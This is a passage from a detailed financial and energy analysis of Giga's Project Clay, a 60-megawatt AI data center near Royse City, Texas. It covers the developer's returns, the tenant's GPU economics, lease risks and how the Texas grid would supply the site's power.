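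Giga may also have a real cost advantage because it makes transformers and switchboards, so it doesn't pay another manufacturer's profit on them. If the site has 60 megawatts of IT load, this probably can't explain the whole gap, because Giga would need to save at least $156 million compared with Hut 8's lowest estimate. Small sites also tend to cost more per megawatt than large ones because some expenses, such as design and permits, don't shrink in proportion to the site's size.

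### What Giga could earn

The simplest measure of a developer's return is yield on cost, a year's income from the building divided by what it cost. If the lease is triple-net and the site costs $384 million, Giga's yield is about 26 percent, and the rent covers that cost in a little under four years.

This calculation has the advantage of not using the number of megawatts. The rent and the cost are the same whether the 60 megawatts is IT load or facility power.

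Giga's yield is higher than the other developers'. Hut 8's rent averages about $604 million a year over the first ten years, or 16 to 19 percent of its expected construction cost. According to The Block, CleanSpark expects an average of about $330 million a year, also 16 to 19 percent of its estimated cost. Giga's yield would fall to the same level if Project Clay cost roughly $525 million to $640 million.

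Risk could explain some of the difference. Giga has ten years of promised rent, while Hut 8 has 15 and CleanSpark has 20, so Giga has to recover its money faster. A landlord would also want a higher return from a weaker tenant. But a 26 percent yield is so far above the others that the most likely explanation is that the $384 million leaves out part of the cost, Giga pays some running costs out of the rent, or both.

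The table below shows how much these possibilities matter. Each row assumes that Giga pays the whole cost at the start and receives $100 million in rent at the end of each year for ten years. The last column is the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the rent exactly repays the investment. The calculation ignores income tax and borrowing, and assumes the building is worth nothing when the lease ends.

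| Assumptions | Cost | Yearly income after running costs | Yield on cost | Ten-year return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-net lease, filed cost | $384 million | $100 million | 26% | 23% |
| Giga pays property tax, staff, insurance and upkeep | $384 million | $82 million | 21% | 17% |
| Giga pays those costs and electricity | $384 million | $55 million | 14% | 7% |
| Triple-net lease, cost of $10 million per MW | $600 million | $100 million | 17% | 11% |
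| Cost of $10 million per MW, and Giga pays property tax, staff, insurance and upkeep | $600 million | $77 million | 13% | 5% |

The running costs in the table are partly Giga's figures and partly assumptions. Property tax is the $7.2 million a year that Giga tells residents the campus will generate. Staff costs are about $3.6 million a year, for 24 people at the middle of Giga's salary range. Insurance and upkeep are assumed to be 2 percent of the building cost each year, and electricity is the $26 million calculated above. If the site cost $600 million and Giga paid all the running costs, including electricity, it would have about $510 million left from the rent after ten years and would not recover the $600 million during the lease.

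Giga understands electricity well, so it is unlikely to have agreed to pay a decade of power bills out of a fixed rent. But a partly gross lease, in which Giga pays some of the operating costs, is possible, and it could cut the return by several percentage points without changing the $1 billion total.

Assuming the building will be worthless after ten years is pessimistic. The land and grid connection should keep their value, and transformers can last for decades. But the cooling and power layout may not suit the chips of 2037, as Hut 8's redesign of Beacon Point suggests. If a $600 million site were still worth half its cost at the end of a triple-net lease, the return would rise from 11 to about 14 percent. Much of Giga's profit could therefore depend on finding a tenant for the years after the lease, and nobody has announced a price for those years yet.

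Borrowing makes the cost of the site matter even more. Suppose Giga borrowed the full cost and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over the ten-year lease. If the site cost $384 million, the payments would be about $57 million a year at 8 percent interest or $68 million at 12 percent, and a triple-net rent of $100 million would cover either comfortably. If it cost $600 million, the payments at 8 percent would be about $89 million a year, leaving only about $11 million of the rent to absorb any problems. At 12 percent they would be about $106 million, more than the rent, so Giga would need a longer loan or a good deal of money from investors.

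Rates that far apart are common in this market. Cape Fear Advisors found that interest rates on loans for AI hardware in 2026 ranged from 7 percent, for debt that relied on a contract with Meta, to 16.9 percent, for some of Fermi's equipment. Loans for buildings are priced somewhat differently because buildings outlast chips, but the lender still depends on whoever has promised to pay the rent.

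## The unnamed tenant and who bears the risk

Giga's tenant has agreed to pay about $100 million a year until 2037, but it probably hasn't secured ten years of income to cover the rent. An AI cloud provider usually rents a building, fills it with chips bought largely on credit, and sells the computing to customers on contracts much shorter than ten years.

### What the tenant has to earn

Neoclouds charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Some customers pay on demand and can stop at any time. Others reserve thousands of chips at an agreed price, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes terms from one month to five years. Reserved chips often earn less per hour than chips rented on demand, but a lender can count on the income.

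Neoclouds compete with hyperscalers largely on price. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, collected on-demand prices in September 2026 and found that the three largest hyperscalers charged $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour, while neoclouds and online marketplaces charged $1.99 to $6.79. Those ranges mix different chips, so the discount on the same chip may be smaller.

Giga hasn't said which chips Project Clay will hold, so this example assumes the tenant fills it with Nvidia's B200, a recent chip with well-documented rental prices. If we also assume that the 60 megawatts is IT load and that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site would hold about 30,000 chips.

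The chips' cost has to be estimated from rents. Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, cites price indexes that put the rent for a B200 chip at $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in early December. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, estimates that a cloud provider recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months at current rents. Nine months of rent comes to $43,000 to $59,000 per chip, or $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion for 30,000 chips.

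The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives lower figures. It puts an AI data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt without computers and $21 million to $31 million with them. The computers would therefore cost about $13 million to $17 million per megawatt, or $0.8 billion to $1 billion for 60 megawatts. The example below uses $50,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion in all, because a site that opens in 2027 will probably hold expensive new chips.

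The table assumes that the tenant borrows the whole $1.5 billion at 10 percent, repays it over four and a half years, and sells 80 percent of its GPU-hours. For electricity, it assumes a PUE of 1.3 and a price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

| Tenant's cost | Per year | Per GPU-hour sold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip loan | $415 million | $1.97 |
| Rent to Giga | $100 million | $0.48 |
| Electricity | $34 million | $0.16 |
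| Total | $549 million | $2.61 |

The rent is less than a fifth of the total. At $6.62 per GPU-hour, the tenant would take in about $1.4 billion a year, which leaves a lot for staff, software and profit. If the 60 megawatts is facility power, the building holds only about 23,000 chips and the rent rises to about 62 cents per GPU-hour, still small compared with the cost of the chips.

Giga's rent is therefore unlikely to ruin its tenant, but the chip loan could. IntuitionLabs cites SemiAnalysis data showing that the rental price of the H100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. SemiAnalysis' current price for the B200 is also $6.62, so if it followed the same path, the B200 would rent for $2.83 by early 2029. The tenant would then earn only 22 cents per GPU-hour more than the costs in the table, with more than two years of loan payments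 left.

### A ten-year lease and three-year customers

Long customer contracts would protect the tenant from a fall like that, but only until they end. CoreWeave is a useful guide because it publishes more about its borrowing than most neoclouds. In August 2026 it borrowed $2.6 billion to buy equipment. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave repays its recent loans over about four and a half years and writes off its equipment over six.

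If Giga's tenant follows the same pattern and Project Clay opens on time, the dates fall like this:

- **2030:** the first customer contracts end.
- **Late 2031:** the tenant makes its last payment on the chips.
- **2033:** the chips reach the end of their life in the tenant's accounts.
- **2037:** the lease ends.

The tenant would have to renew its customer contracts or find new customers about three times, and it would probably have to buy a second set of chips. Nobody can know today what those chips will cost or whether they will suit the building.

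Some customers already have more computing than they want. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI startups are quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. Parekh (2026) gives a larger example in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic handed chips back to SpaceX, which cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell generation from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour. Parekh also mentions a 90-day notice period, which is very short compared with a ten-year lease.

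The customers' finances are also a concern. AI developers sell their output by the token, a small piece of text, and token prices have dropped this year while GPU rents have risen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses are using more AI, but their spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users are slowing their spending the most. A neocloud can charge high rents for a while to customers who lose money on the GPUs they rent, but probably not for ten years.

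So far this has barely affected rents. The B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months on Ornn's index, and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. According to Сизов, new US limits on serving Chinese customers caused a small, brief dip in on-demand prices. Even SpaceX's reduced rent is above both indexes, so it may reflect one expensive contract more than the market.

### How long do chips keep earning?

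Chips often work for many years, but people in the industry disagree about how long they earn more than they cost to run, which is what matters to the tenant.

CoreWeave lengthened its estimate of its chips' useful life from five years to six in 2023, citing better hardware, software and data center design. A company has some reason to prefer a long estimate, because spreading the cost of chips over more years raises each year's reported profit. But rents give some support to the longer figure. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median posted price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, even though the chips were two years older. The oldest group, from before 2020, still rented for $1.06.

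The same index can also support a shorter life. The oldest group's price had fallen by 40 percent in those two years, while the newest group's had risen from $2.12 to $5.45. A tenant with only 60 megawatts can't just add new chips beside the old ones. Each old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much, so it may be profitable to replace chips that still work.

Lenders also act as if chips lose their value quickly. CoreWeave's lenders want their money back about a year and a half before the equipment is fully written off. SpaceX, which rating agencies consider very likely to repay its debts (investment grade), is paying for its leased GPUs over 4.75 years. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) writes that lenders increasingly base the size of GPU loans on customers' committed payments rather than on the chips' possible resale value.

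The H100's fall to $2.83 is weaker evidence for a short life than it seems, because it is measured from late 2023, when chips were so scarce that almost any later price would look low. Sarı's figures start a year later and show a rise for the group that includes the H100.

On balance, the current evidence supports a useful life of six years or more for GPUs, but it comes from a period of shortage. SemiAnalysis compared the search for GPUs in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out, and customers will take old chips when supply is that tight. If supply caught up, older chips would probably lose their customers first.

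For Giga, a long chip life matters mostly after 2031. In the example above, once the tenant has paid for its chips, it needs only about 64 cents per GPU-hour to cover rent and electricity. Even chips from before 2020 rent for more than that today. The first five years are therefore probably the riskiest for Giga, unless the tenant borrows heavily again for a second set of chips.

### How a lease supports a construction loan

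A half-built data center without a tenant is poor security for a loan, since the lender would have to find a customer before it could earn anything. A signed lease lets the lender lend against future rent before the building exists. Converge Digest's *Hut 8 Secures $4.25B Investment-Grade Financing for 352 MW Campus* (2026) reports that Hut 8 raised $4.25 billion this way for the first phase of Beacon Point. That is about 43 percent of the promised rent.

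Lenders base the size of a loan on the rent, and they want the rent to exceed the loan payments in case something goes wrong. If Giga's rent is level and triple-net, and a lender wants it to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, Giga could afford payments of about $77 million a year. Over ten years, those payments would repay a loan of about $516 million at 8 percent interest or $435 million at 12 percent. Either loan would cover the $384 million cost in the state filing. If the site instead costs $600 million, Giga would need another $84 million to $165 million from investors or its own profits.

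The interest rate depends heavily on who promises to pay. CoreWeave took out the 7 percent loan that relied on Meta's contract, and it pays 9 to 15 percent on equipment loans that it guarantees itself, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The 15 percent loan dates from 2023, when lenders had less experience with the business, so 9 to 11 percent is the fairer comparison. In late November, CoreWeave was reportedly seeking another $4.3 billion against its Meta contract at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026).

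Smaller neoclouds can borrow cheaply in the same way. Lambda raised $1 billion for servers in October at a fixed 6.78 percent. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that two investment-grade customers had committed to the computing. Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade. So even if Giga's tenant has weak credit, it could have a strong customer whose payments support the rent. Giga's lender would want to know whether it has a legal claim on those payments, because the lender that financed the chips may have taken the first claim.

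Contract terms matter almost as much as the tenant's rating, and lenders particularly value take-or-pay leases. PTC describes one that Applied Digital, another data center developer, signed with an investment-grade hyperscaler for 210 megawatts over 15 years.

Lenders also prefer to have someone else's money at risk before their own. SpaceX paid 15 percent of the cost of its leased GPUs up front, and CoreWeave's August loan covered only 70 percent of the cost of its chips. In a building lease, a deposit or a bank's letter of credit gives lenders similar protection. A deposit of one year's rent at Project Clay would be about $100 million, enough to support Giga for a year while it looked for a new tenant.

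Buyers of finished data centers have similar standards. The research firm Sightline Climate describes a benchmark from the investment company Blackstone of $15 million per megawatt for a site with an investment-grade tenant and a triple-net lease of 10 to 20 years. At that price, a 60-megawatt site would be worth $900 million, well above what Project Clay is likely to cost. Giga's lease is just long enough to qualify, but nobody outside the deal knows whether the tenant is investment-grade or the lease is triple-net.

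### How Google's guarantee worked at River Bend

A neocloud without a strong credit rating can have a company with a stronger one back its lease. Hut 8's River Bend campus is a good example because its tenant, Fluidstack, is a neocloud, like Giga's tenant.

Hut 8's 15-year lease to Fluidstack is worth about $7 billion, judging by the totals for Hut 8's two campuses in The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026). When Hut 8 announced the lease in December 2025, it said Google would back Fluidstack's lease payments, and the related costs that the landlord passes on, for the whole base term. If Fluidstack stops paying, Hut 8 can turn to one of the richest companies in the world. Quartz reports that every Hut 8 lease now has an investment-grade tenant or backer.

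Investors seem to have treated the guarantee as nearly as good as having a top-rated tenant. Glitchwire, a minor technology site, reports that Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of investment-grade notes to finance River Bend. The notes equal about 46 percent of the promised rent, slightly more than the 43 percent at Beacon Point, where the tenant itself is highly rated.

Guarantors can also promise to repay the lender directly. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google is doing this for part of a $16 billion package for a Texas data center that Anthropic will use. Chipmakers have a reason to help too, because a neocloud that can't get a building can't use more chips. CFi.CN puts Nvidia's guarantees for its cloud customers at up to $118 billion, and AMD has offered support for TensorWave's project in Texas. This help is less reassuring in a market-wide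 downturn, because the chipmaker's sales would be falling just as its guarantees came due.

### What is known about Giga's tenant

Giga has described its tenant only as a US-based AI cloud provider, and withholding the name is normal. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that Hut 8 also withheld its Beacon Point tenant's name, but told investors that the tenant was a "high-investment-grade company". Lenders and shareholders can learn a lot about a tenant's credit from that phrase, but almost nothing from Giga's description.

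The tenant is probably below investment grade. Few neoclouds have investment-grade ratings, and even CoreWeave, one of the largest, pays much higher interest when it borrows on its own credit. Giga's announcement also mentions neither a strong rating nor a guarantee, though either would have made it more impressive. This omission is only mild evidence that the tenant has neither, because Giga has no public shareholders to reassure and the tenant may have insisted on confidentiality.

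As of 5 December 2026, no tenant, lender or guarantor appears to have publicly identified itself. Giga could have covered the grading and some equipment from its own factories, but the work costs far more than it could fund from its sales. It has very probably found a lender, an investor or an advance from the tenant that it has not disclosed. The state filing rules out tenant funding, but it dates from June, when the form still listed no tenant.

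Giga's risk also depends on which company signed the lease. Large businesses often use subsidiaries for single projects, as CoreWeave did for its August loan. If the tenant is a subsidiary with few assets and its parent gave no guarantee, even a wealthy parent could let the subsidiary fail and owe Giga nothing.

### If the building opens late

Giga's schedule is ambitious. Each month of delay would put off about $8.3 million in rent, while Giga would pay about $4.4 million in interest on $435 million of construction debt at 12 percent.

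The tenant has more to lose from a delay. If it had already taken delivery of $1.5 billion of chips, interest at 10 percent would cost it $12.5 million a month while they sat idle. It would also miss about $116 million a month in sales, at $6.62 an hour per chip. CoreWeave closed its latest loan in August 2026 and starts repaying it in February 2027. On similar terms, the tenant could owe loan payments before a late building opened.

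Data center leases often make the landlord pay for delays, and many let the tenant leave if the building is late enough. Giga has not said whether its lease does. A right to leave would be most dangerous to Giga if GPU rents fell during the delay, because the tenant might then want to leave.

### If the tenant fails or rents fall

If GPU rents fall and the lease is take-or-pay, the tenant's shareholders lose first, because the tenant still owes Giga the full rent and still owes the lender for the chips. Giga loses nothing until the tenant stops paying. If the tenant can leave early, however, some of that risk moves to Giga straight away.

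A bankrupt tenant in the United States can give up a lease, and the law limits what the landlord can then claim for future rent. For real estate, the limit is the rent for one year or for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. Suppose Giga's tenant failed after four years, with $600 million still to pay. Giga could claim only about $100 million of that, plus any overdue rent, and might collect only a fraction of its claim. A guarantor that is still solvent generally remains liable for the full amount, which is a large part of why a guarantee like Google's is so valuable.

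Giga would also need a new tenant. If it found one after a year at 30 percent less rent, it would collect $350 million over the rest of the term instead of $600 million. The new rent of $70 million a year would not cover the $77 million in yearly payments on the loan in the earlier example. Giga would still owe about $316 million on that loan, and the lender would have to accept slower repayment or take over the site.

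The damage to Giga would depend largely on why the tenant failed. If the tenant had borrowed too much or been badly managed while GPU rents stayed high, the lender that took its chips would want to keep them running. Rent and electricity at Project Clay come to about $134 million a year, and the chips could earn ten times that at current prices, so the lender or a rival neocloud would probably be willing to take over the lease. A general slump would be much worse, because Giga would be competing with many other landlords for tenants.

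CFi.CN mentions a worry that chipmakers will produce more chips than data centers can house. Such a surplus would lower GPU rents and hurt the tenant, but it would make a finished building with power more valuable. Giga might then be able to replace a failed tenant at a higher rent.

Giga's other businesses could be at risk, depending on what its lender required. Developers often set up a separate company for each project so that lenders can claim only that project's assets. Giga AFM LLC, the listed owner of BT Gateway, may be such a company. But lenders can ask for more protection when a developer has a short record. Core Scientific, another miner turned AI landlord, had to provide a parent-company guarantee for a recent short-term loan, and any fee from a departing tenant must go first to repaying that loan. If Giga's lender got a similar guarantee, Giga could lose its factories as well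 as the data center if the Hunt County tenant failed.

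## Where 60 megawatts of electricity comes from

Project Clay will get its power from the Texas grid. Giga Energy tells residents that the supplier will be Farmers Electric Cooperative, a utility owned by its customers. Farmers buys its electricity wholesale from Rayburn Electric, a larger cooperative that owns a gas plant and also buys from other generators.

### From the power plants to Royse City

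The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a stand-alone grid that serves about 90 percent of the state's demand, according to *Data Center Growth in Texas* by Lin, Arzumanyan and colleagues. Power plants all over the state feed into the grid, and nobody can direct one plant's output to one customer. Project Clay will therefore run on the grid's usual mix of gas, coal, nuclear, wind and solar power, whatever contracts Farmers and Rayburn sign.

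Transformers at each power plant raise the voltage, usually to 138,000 or 345,000 volts in Texas. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the wires lose less energy as heat. Transmission lines carry the power across the state to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage. Smaller lines called feeders then take the power to homes and businesses. A data center can have its own feeders from a substation, or its own substation connected directly to a transmission line.

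Farmers Electric Cooperative runs the last part of this route. It serves more than 50,000 homes and businesses across 12 counties, including Hunt, according to its home battery page, *Farmers x BASE*. Texas Electric Cooperatives' *TEC and Rayburn Electric* lists Farmers as one of the four local cooperatives that Rayburn supplies. Rayburn has more than 265 miles of transmission line in ERCOT, according to Alliance to Save Energy's *Rayburn Electric Cooperative*.

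Rayburn bought a 758-megawatt gas plant in Sherman, north of Dallas, in 2023 and is expanding the site to more than 1,300 megawatts, according to *Rayburn Electric Helps Silicon Prairie Prep for Explosive Growth* from NRECA, the national association of electric cooperatives. Hoodline's *Sherman Scores 570-Megawatt Gas Plant As Data Center Gold Rush* (2026) puts the cost of the new plant at the site at about $685 million and its opening in 2028. Project Clay is due in spring 2027, so it will probably run through at least one summer before the new plant opens.

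How large 60 megawatts looks depends on which part of this system we compare it with.

| Part of the system | Peak demand | Project Clay's 60 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All of ERCOT, record set in 2023 | 85,500 MW | 0.07% |
| Rayburn, 2016 | About 1,000 MW | 6% |
| 50,000 homes at 4 kilowatts each, a rough stand-in for Farmers | 200 MW | 30% |

The ERCOT record comes from S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025), and Rayburn's peak from a presentation by Rayburn Country Electric Cooperative (2016), as Rayburn was then called. Rayburn's demand has very likely grown since. The Farmers row is a guess based on EnergyCapital HTX's figure for a household at peak. The true share is probably smaller, because some members are businesses that use much more than a house. Project Clay would still be an exceptionally large customer for Farmers, though it would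 add very little to demand on the state's grid.

The site could use 526 gigawatt-hours in a year, enough to supply about 37,500 Texas homes at roughly 14 megawatt-hours each. That is two and a half times the 15,000 homes in EnergyCapital HTX's comparison. Both numbers are right, because homes use far more power on a hot afternoon than on average, while a busy data center draws nearly the same amount day and night.

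### Why the site needs its own feeders

Utilities serve large customers with three-phase circuits, in which power equals voltage times current times the square root of three. (This ignores a small correction for the way some equipment draws current.) At 24,900 volts, one of the two voltages that Giga's switchgear accepts, 60 megawatts requires:

60,000,000 ÷ (1.73 × 24,900) ≈ 1,390 amperes

A main feeder typically carries at most about 600 amperes, or about 26 megawatts at this voltage. Project Clay would therefore need at least three feeders, and a fourth if Giga wanted to keep the whole site running when one failed.

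The table also includes 78 megawatts, which the site would draw if Giga's 60 megawatts is IT load and the PUE is 1.3.

| Connection voltage | Current at 60 MW | Current at 78 MW | 600-ampere feeders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,900 volts | 1,390 amperes | 1,810 amperes | 3 or 4 |
| 35,000 volts | 990 amperes | 1,290 amperes | 2 or 3 |
| 138,000 volts | 250 amperes | 330 amperes | None, but the site needs its own substation |

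Giga has not published the connection voltage, the name of the substation or the number of megawatts that Farmers has agreed to deliver. Its page for residents mentions "dedicated feeds", which suggests one of the two lower voltages, though a developer could use the same words for a transmission connection.

### Is the capacity really unused?

Giga said in its November announcement that the data center would not use distribution capacity that serves existing homes and businesses, as Bacudo reported. On its page for residents, Giga says the campus will run on "existing, unused capacity from Farmers Electric".

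The first claim is plausible. A dedicated feeder serves only one customer, so Project Clay would not add to the load on its neighbors' lines. New feeders would also explain why a site that relies on existing capacity needs grid upgrades. The spare capacity could be at a substation or on a transmission line, with no feeder yet to deliver the power to the site.

It's less clear where 60 spare megawatts would be. The transformers in a rural substation often handle only a few tens of megawatts in total, so few rural substations could spare 60. More likely, a transmission line has spare capacity and Giga is paying for new transformers to use it. Giga could also be reusing power from its 40-megawatt Project Royse, but that would fall 20 megawatts short, and nothing published connects the project to this site.

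Utilities also keep spare capacity so that one transformer can take over when another fails, and so that they can connect new customers without rebuilding every year. Farmers describes its territory as fast-growing. By EnergyCapital HTX's measure, 60 megawatts could serve 15,000 future homes at peak, and if Project Clay uses that capacity, Farmers will have to expand sooner. Later residents could end up paying for that expansion even if Giga keeps its promise about existing homes.

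The word "power" on the residents' page raises a bigger problem, because power lines can have spare capacity when power plants have little. On an August evening, as solar output fades, a substation can be at half its capacity while nearly every available plant in Texas is running. Project Clay would still add 60 megawatts to demand then, even if its own lines were lightly loaded.

In the Texas market, no one has to secure a power plant in advance for a new customer. Lin and colleagues describe ERCOT as an "energy-only" market, which pays generators mainly for the electricity they deliver. Some other US grids also pay plants to be available in future years. ERCOT instead relies largely on companies building plants to earn the very high prices paid during shortages.

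Rayburn may have idle capacity on a mild spring night, but there is little sign that it has any at the summer peak. Its demand in 2016 was already about 1,000 megawatts, more than its 758-megawatt plant can produce, and at the time it met most of its needs through contracts. It may have signed contracts for more power than its members need, which would make Giga's description fair, but neither company has published evidence of this.

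Rayburn's spare supply, if it has any, may not last long. In an interview reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Rayburn's chief executive said demand was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year and that Rayburn was negotiating with its first data center customer, which wanted 400 megawatts. Even if applied to Rayburn's 2016 peak demand, that growth rate adds 40 to 50 megawatts a year, so ordinary growth would use up 60 megawatts in little more than a year.

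Giga says it is paying for wires, but it has not announced any new generation. Rayburn's new plant costs about $1.2 million per megawatt, so 60 megawatts of similar capacity would cost about $72 million. Some developers pair a data center with a power plant. ERCOT (2026) reports that in April regulators approved pairing a 265-megawatt data center with a wind farm of almost the same capacity in Armstrong County. Using an existing wind farm doesn't add generation either, but the conditions for these arrangements require the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power before an expected grid emergency.

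Farmers could settle much of this, but it appears to have made no public statement about Giga or data centers. The most useful facts would be the rating of the equipment that will serve the site, the highest load on that equipment so far, and how Rayburn plans to cover the extra demand in summer. Without these facts, Giga's claim about local lines is believable, but there is no independent support for its claim about unused power.

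### Senate Bill 6 and the 75-megawatt threshold

Texas legislators responded to the data center boom in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which gives the state's Public Utility Commission the job of setting connection rules for very large customers. The law's threshold is 75 megawatts of total demand at a single site, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas ERCOT market and large-load connections for AI data centers*. A customer above that size must:

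- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study
- show that it controls the land
- disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one
- disclose its backup generators
- put up money or other security to show that it is serious

Large customers that connect after 2025 must also be ready to cut their use when ERCOT orders utilities to shed load in an emergency.

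These rules may still apply to a 60-megawatt site. The law allows the commission to set a threshold below 75 megawatts, and it is unconfirmed whether the commission has done so. It is also unclear whether Giga's 60 megawatts refers to facility power or IT load. Facility power of 60 megawatts would be comfortably below 75, but an IT load of 60 megawatts would put the site over the threshold at any PUE above 1.25, and well over it at Hut 8's ratios.

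A developer has good reason to stay under the threshold, so this is mild evidence that Giga meant facility power. But Giga's earlier sites were all 40 megawatts or less, so it may simply build small sites.

Under the single-site rule, several smaller data centers can together use as much power as a large load without any of them being classified as a large load. Project Clay, Project Royse and Project Lavon, another 40-megawatt Giga site nearby, would total 140 megawatts. If the three share a transmission line or a wholesale supplier, their combined effect matters more than the size of any one site.

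The emergency rule could affect Farmers' other members the most. Big Country, another Texas cooperative, explains in Texas Co-op Power that ERCOT can order utilities to shed a percentage of their load, which can lead to rolling outages. If ERCOT told Farmers to cut 10 percent while its other members were using 200 megawatts and Project Clay 60, Farmers would have to shed 26 megawatts. If the data center kept drawing grid power, the other members would lose 13 percent of their supply instead of 10. Switching it to its own generators would cut 60 megawatts, more than twice the required amount, so no home would need to lose power.

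Farmers could write such a requirement into its contract with Giga even if Senate Bill 6 doesn't apply. Big Country says it must serve customers without discrimination, but that a large facility can't connect until it accepts the cooperative's terms. Some cooperatives already hold large customers to similar standards. In TCEC's *Protecting Members from Large Load Risk*, a Texas cooperative says its policy follows the principles of Senate Bill 6. Farmers has not published its terms for Project Clay.

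### A queue five times the size of the grid

Size also affects how long a data center waits to connect to the grid. ERCOT has to check whether the transmission system can carry each large new load safely, and requests have grown much faster than anyone can study them. In September 2025, S&P Global reported that ERCOT might have to connect as much as 188 gigawatts of new large loads by 2030. By May 2026, requests had reached 439 gigawatts, about 89 percent of it for data centers, according to *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026). The total is about five times the most electricity Texans have ever used at once.

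Developers will never build most of this. The Texas Tribune describes speculators buying land across the state in the hope of a data center deal, and a developer can request power at several sites when it intends to build at only one. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires fees and disclosures that make it expensive to hold a place in the queue for a project that may never be built.

ERCOT used to study requests one at a time. This works badly when there are hundreds, because ERCOT has to assume in each study which earlier projects will go ahead, and if a large one withdraws, the later studies can be wrong. ERCOT's board has now approved a plan, called Batch Zero, to study a large group of projects together. San Angelo LIVE!'s *San Angelo May End Up With a Data Center It Can’t Regulate* reports that the change could speed up some projects and leave others behind.

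A site under 75 megawatts can normally avoid ERCOT's large-load study. The local utility still has to check its own lines and substations, and may have to consult the owner of the transmission line, but this review usually involves one customer and a few pieces of equipment. A small site is also more likely to fit on existing lines. New transmission lines take years to plan and build, so avoiding one can save more time than avoiding the queue for ERCOT's study.

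This makes Giga's spring 2027 opening more credible than it would be for a 600-megawatt campus. It also makes small sites more valuable while larger ones wait, especially after Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on data center connections in the summer (Martucci, 2026, *NRG nears 1.2-GW hyperscaler deal amid Texas data center pause*). Giga would still have needed an agreement with Farmers, and neither company has said whether or when they signed one.

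The 75-megawatt threshold in the Texas law makes sense for transmission planning across a grid of 85,500 megawatts. But for a cooperative with perhaps a few hundred megawatts of demand, a 60-megawatt customer can cause many of the problems that the law was meant to prevent. In South Carolina, Central Electric Power Cooperative applies its special rate to large customers that need as little as 20 megawatts, according to Who's On The Move's *Central adopts new rate for data centers, other major power users*.

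### Who pays for the grid?

Giga says it is investing in the dedicated feeds and local upgrades, and that the upgrades will strengthen the local grid. If Giga pays the full cost of both, Farmers' members avoid the most obvious expense. But Giga has not said how much it is paying, or whether Farmers will return any of the money by charging it lower rates, as utilities sometimes do for large customers.

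The cost of transmission is harder to assign to one customer. Texas spreads it across all of ERCOT, so a household in Houston helps pay for a new line in Hunt County. To set each local utility's share, ERCOT records how much electricity the utility was using at the moment of highest demand in each of June, July, August and September (ERCOT, 2016). A utility that accounts for 1 percent of average demand across those four moments pays about 1 percent of the cost.

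If Project Clay drew 60 megawatts at all four peaks, it would add 60 megawatts to the load its suppliers are charged for. At an assumed $70 per kilowatt per year, that would be $4.2 million a year. Farmers could bill the data center for the whole amount, or spread it over all its sales, in which case other members would pay part of it.

A large customer can also avoid the charge by cutting its use for a few hours on the hottest days. The lines still cost the same, so other customers pay more. Bitcoin miners can cut their use easily, but an AI tenant would lose valuable computing time. Giga also says its permit limits the site's generators to emergencies and maintenance. Project Clay is therefore likely to pay more of its share than a mine would. Senate Bill 6 required the commission to review this way of setting the charge, so the rules could change during the lease.

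Cheap government loans can lower the cost of new transmission lines, but they don't determine who pays for them. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) reports a federal loan of $3.26 billion for roughly 100 Texas transmission projects. The borrower still has to repay the loan, and utilities normally recover such costs from their customers.

Data centers can also raise bills by raising the wholesale price of electricity. When demand grows faster than supply, ERCOT has to use more expensive plants more often. Farmers passes changes in Rayburn's wholesale costs on to its members through an adjustment on their bills, according to CallMePower, a price comparison site. A rise of $1 per megawatt-hour would cost a typical home about $14 a year. Project Clay is too small to cause such a rise alone, but hundreds of data centers together might.

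Members have some protection against this. Farmers Electric Cooperative (2018) said it preferred long-term contracts to wholesale deals that reset every year, and Power Magazine cites the argument that owning power plants shields Rayburn's members from volatile prices. Both protections cover only the supply the cooperatives have already secured. If Rayburn has to buy extra power for Project Clay at the summer peak, Farmers' members are protected only if the data center pays the actual cost of that power.

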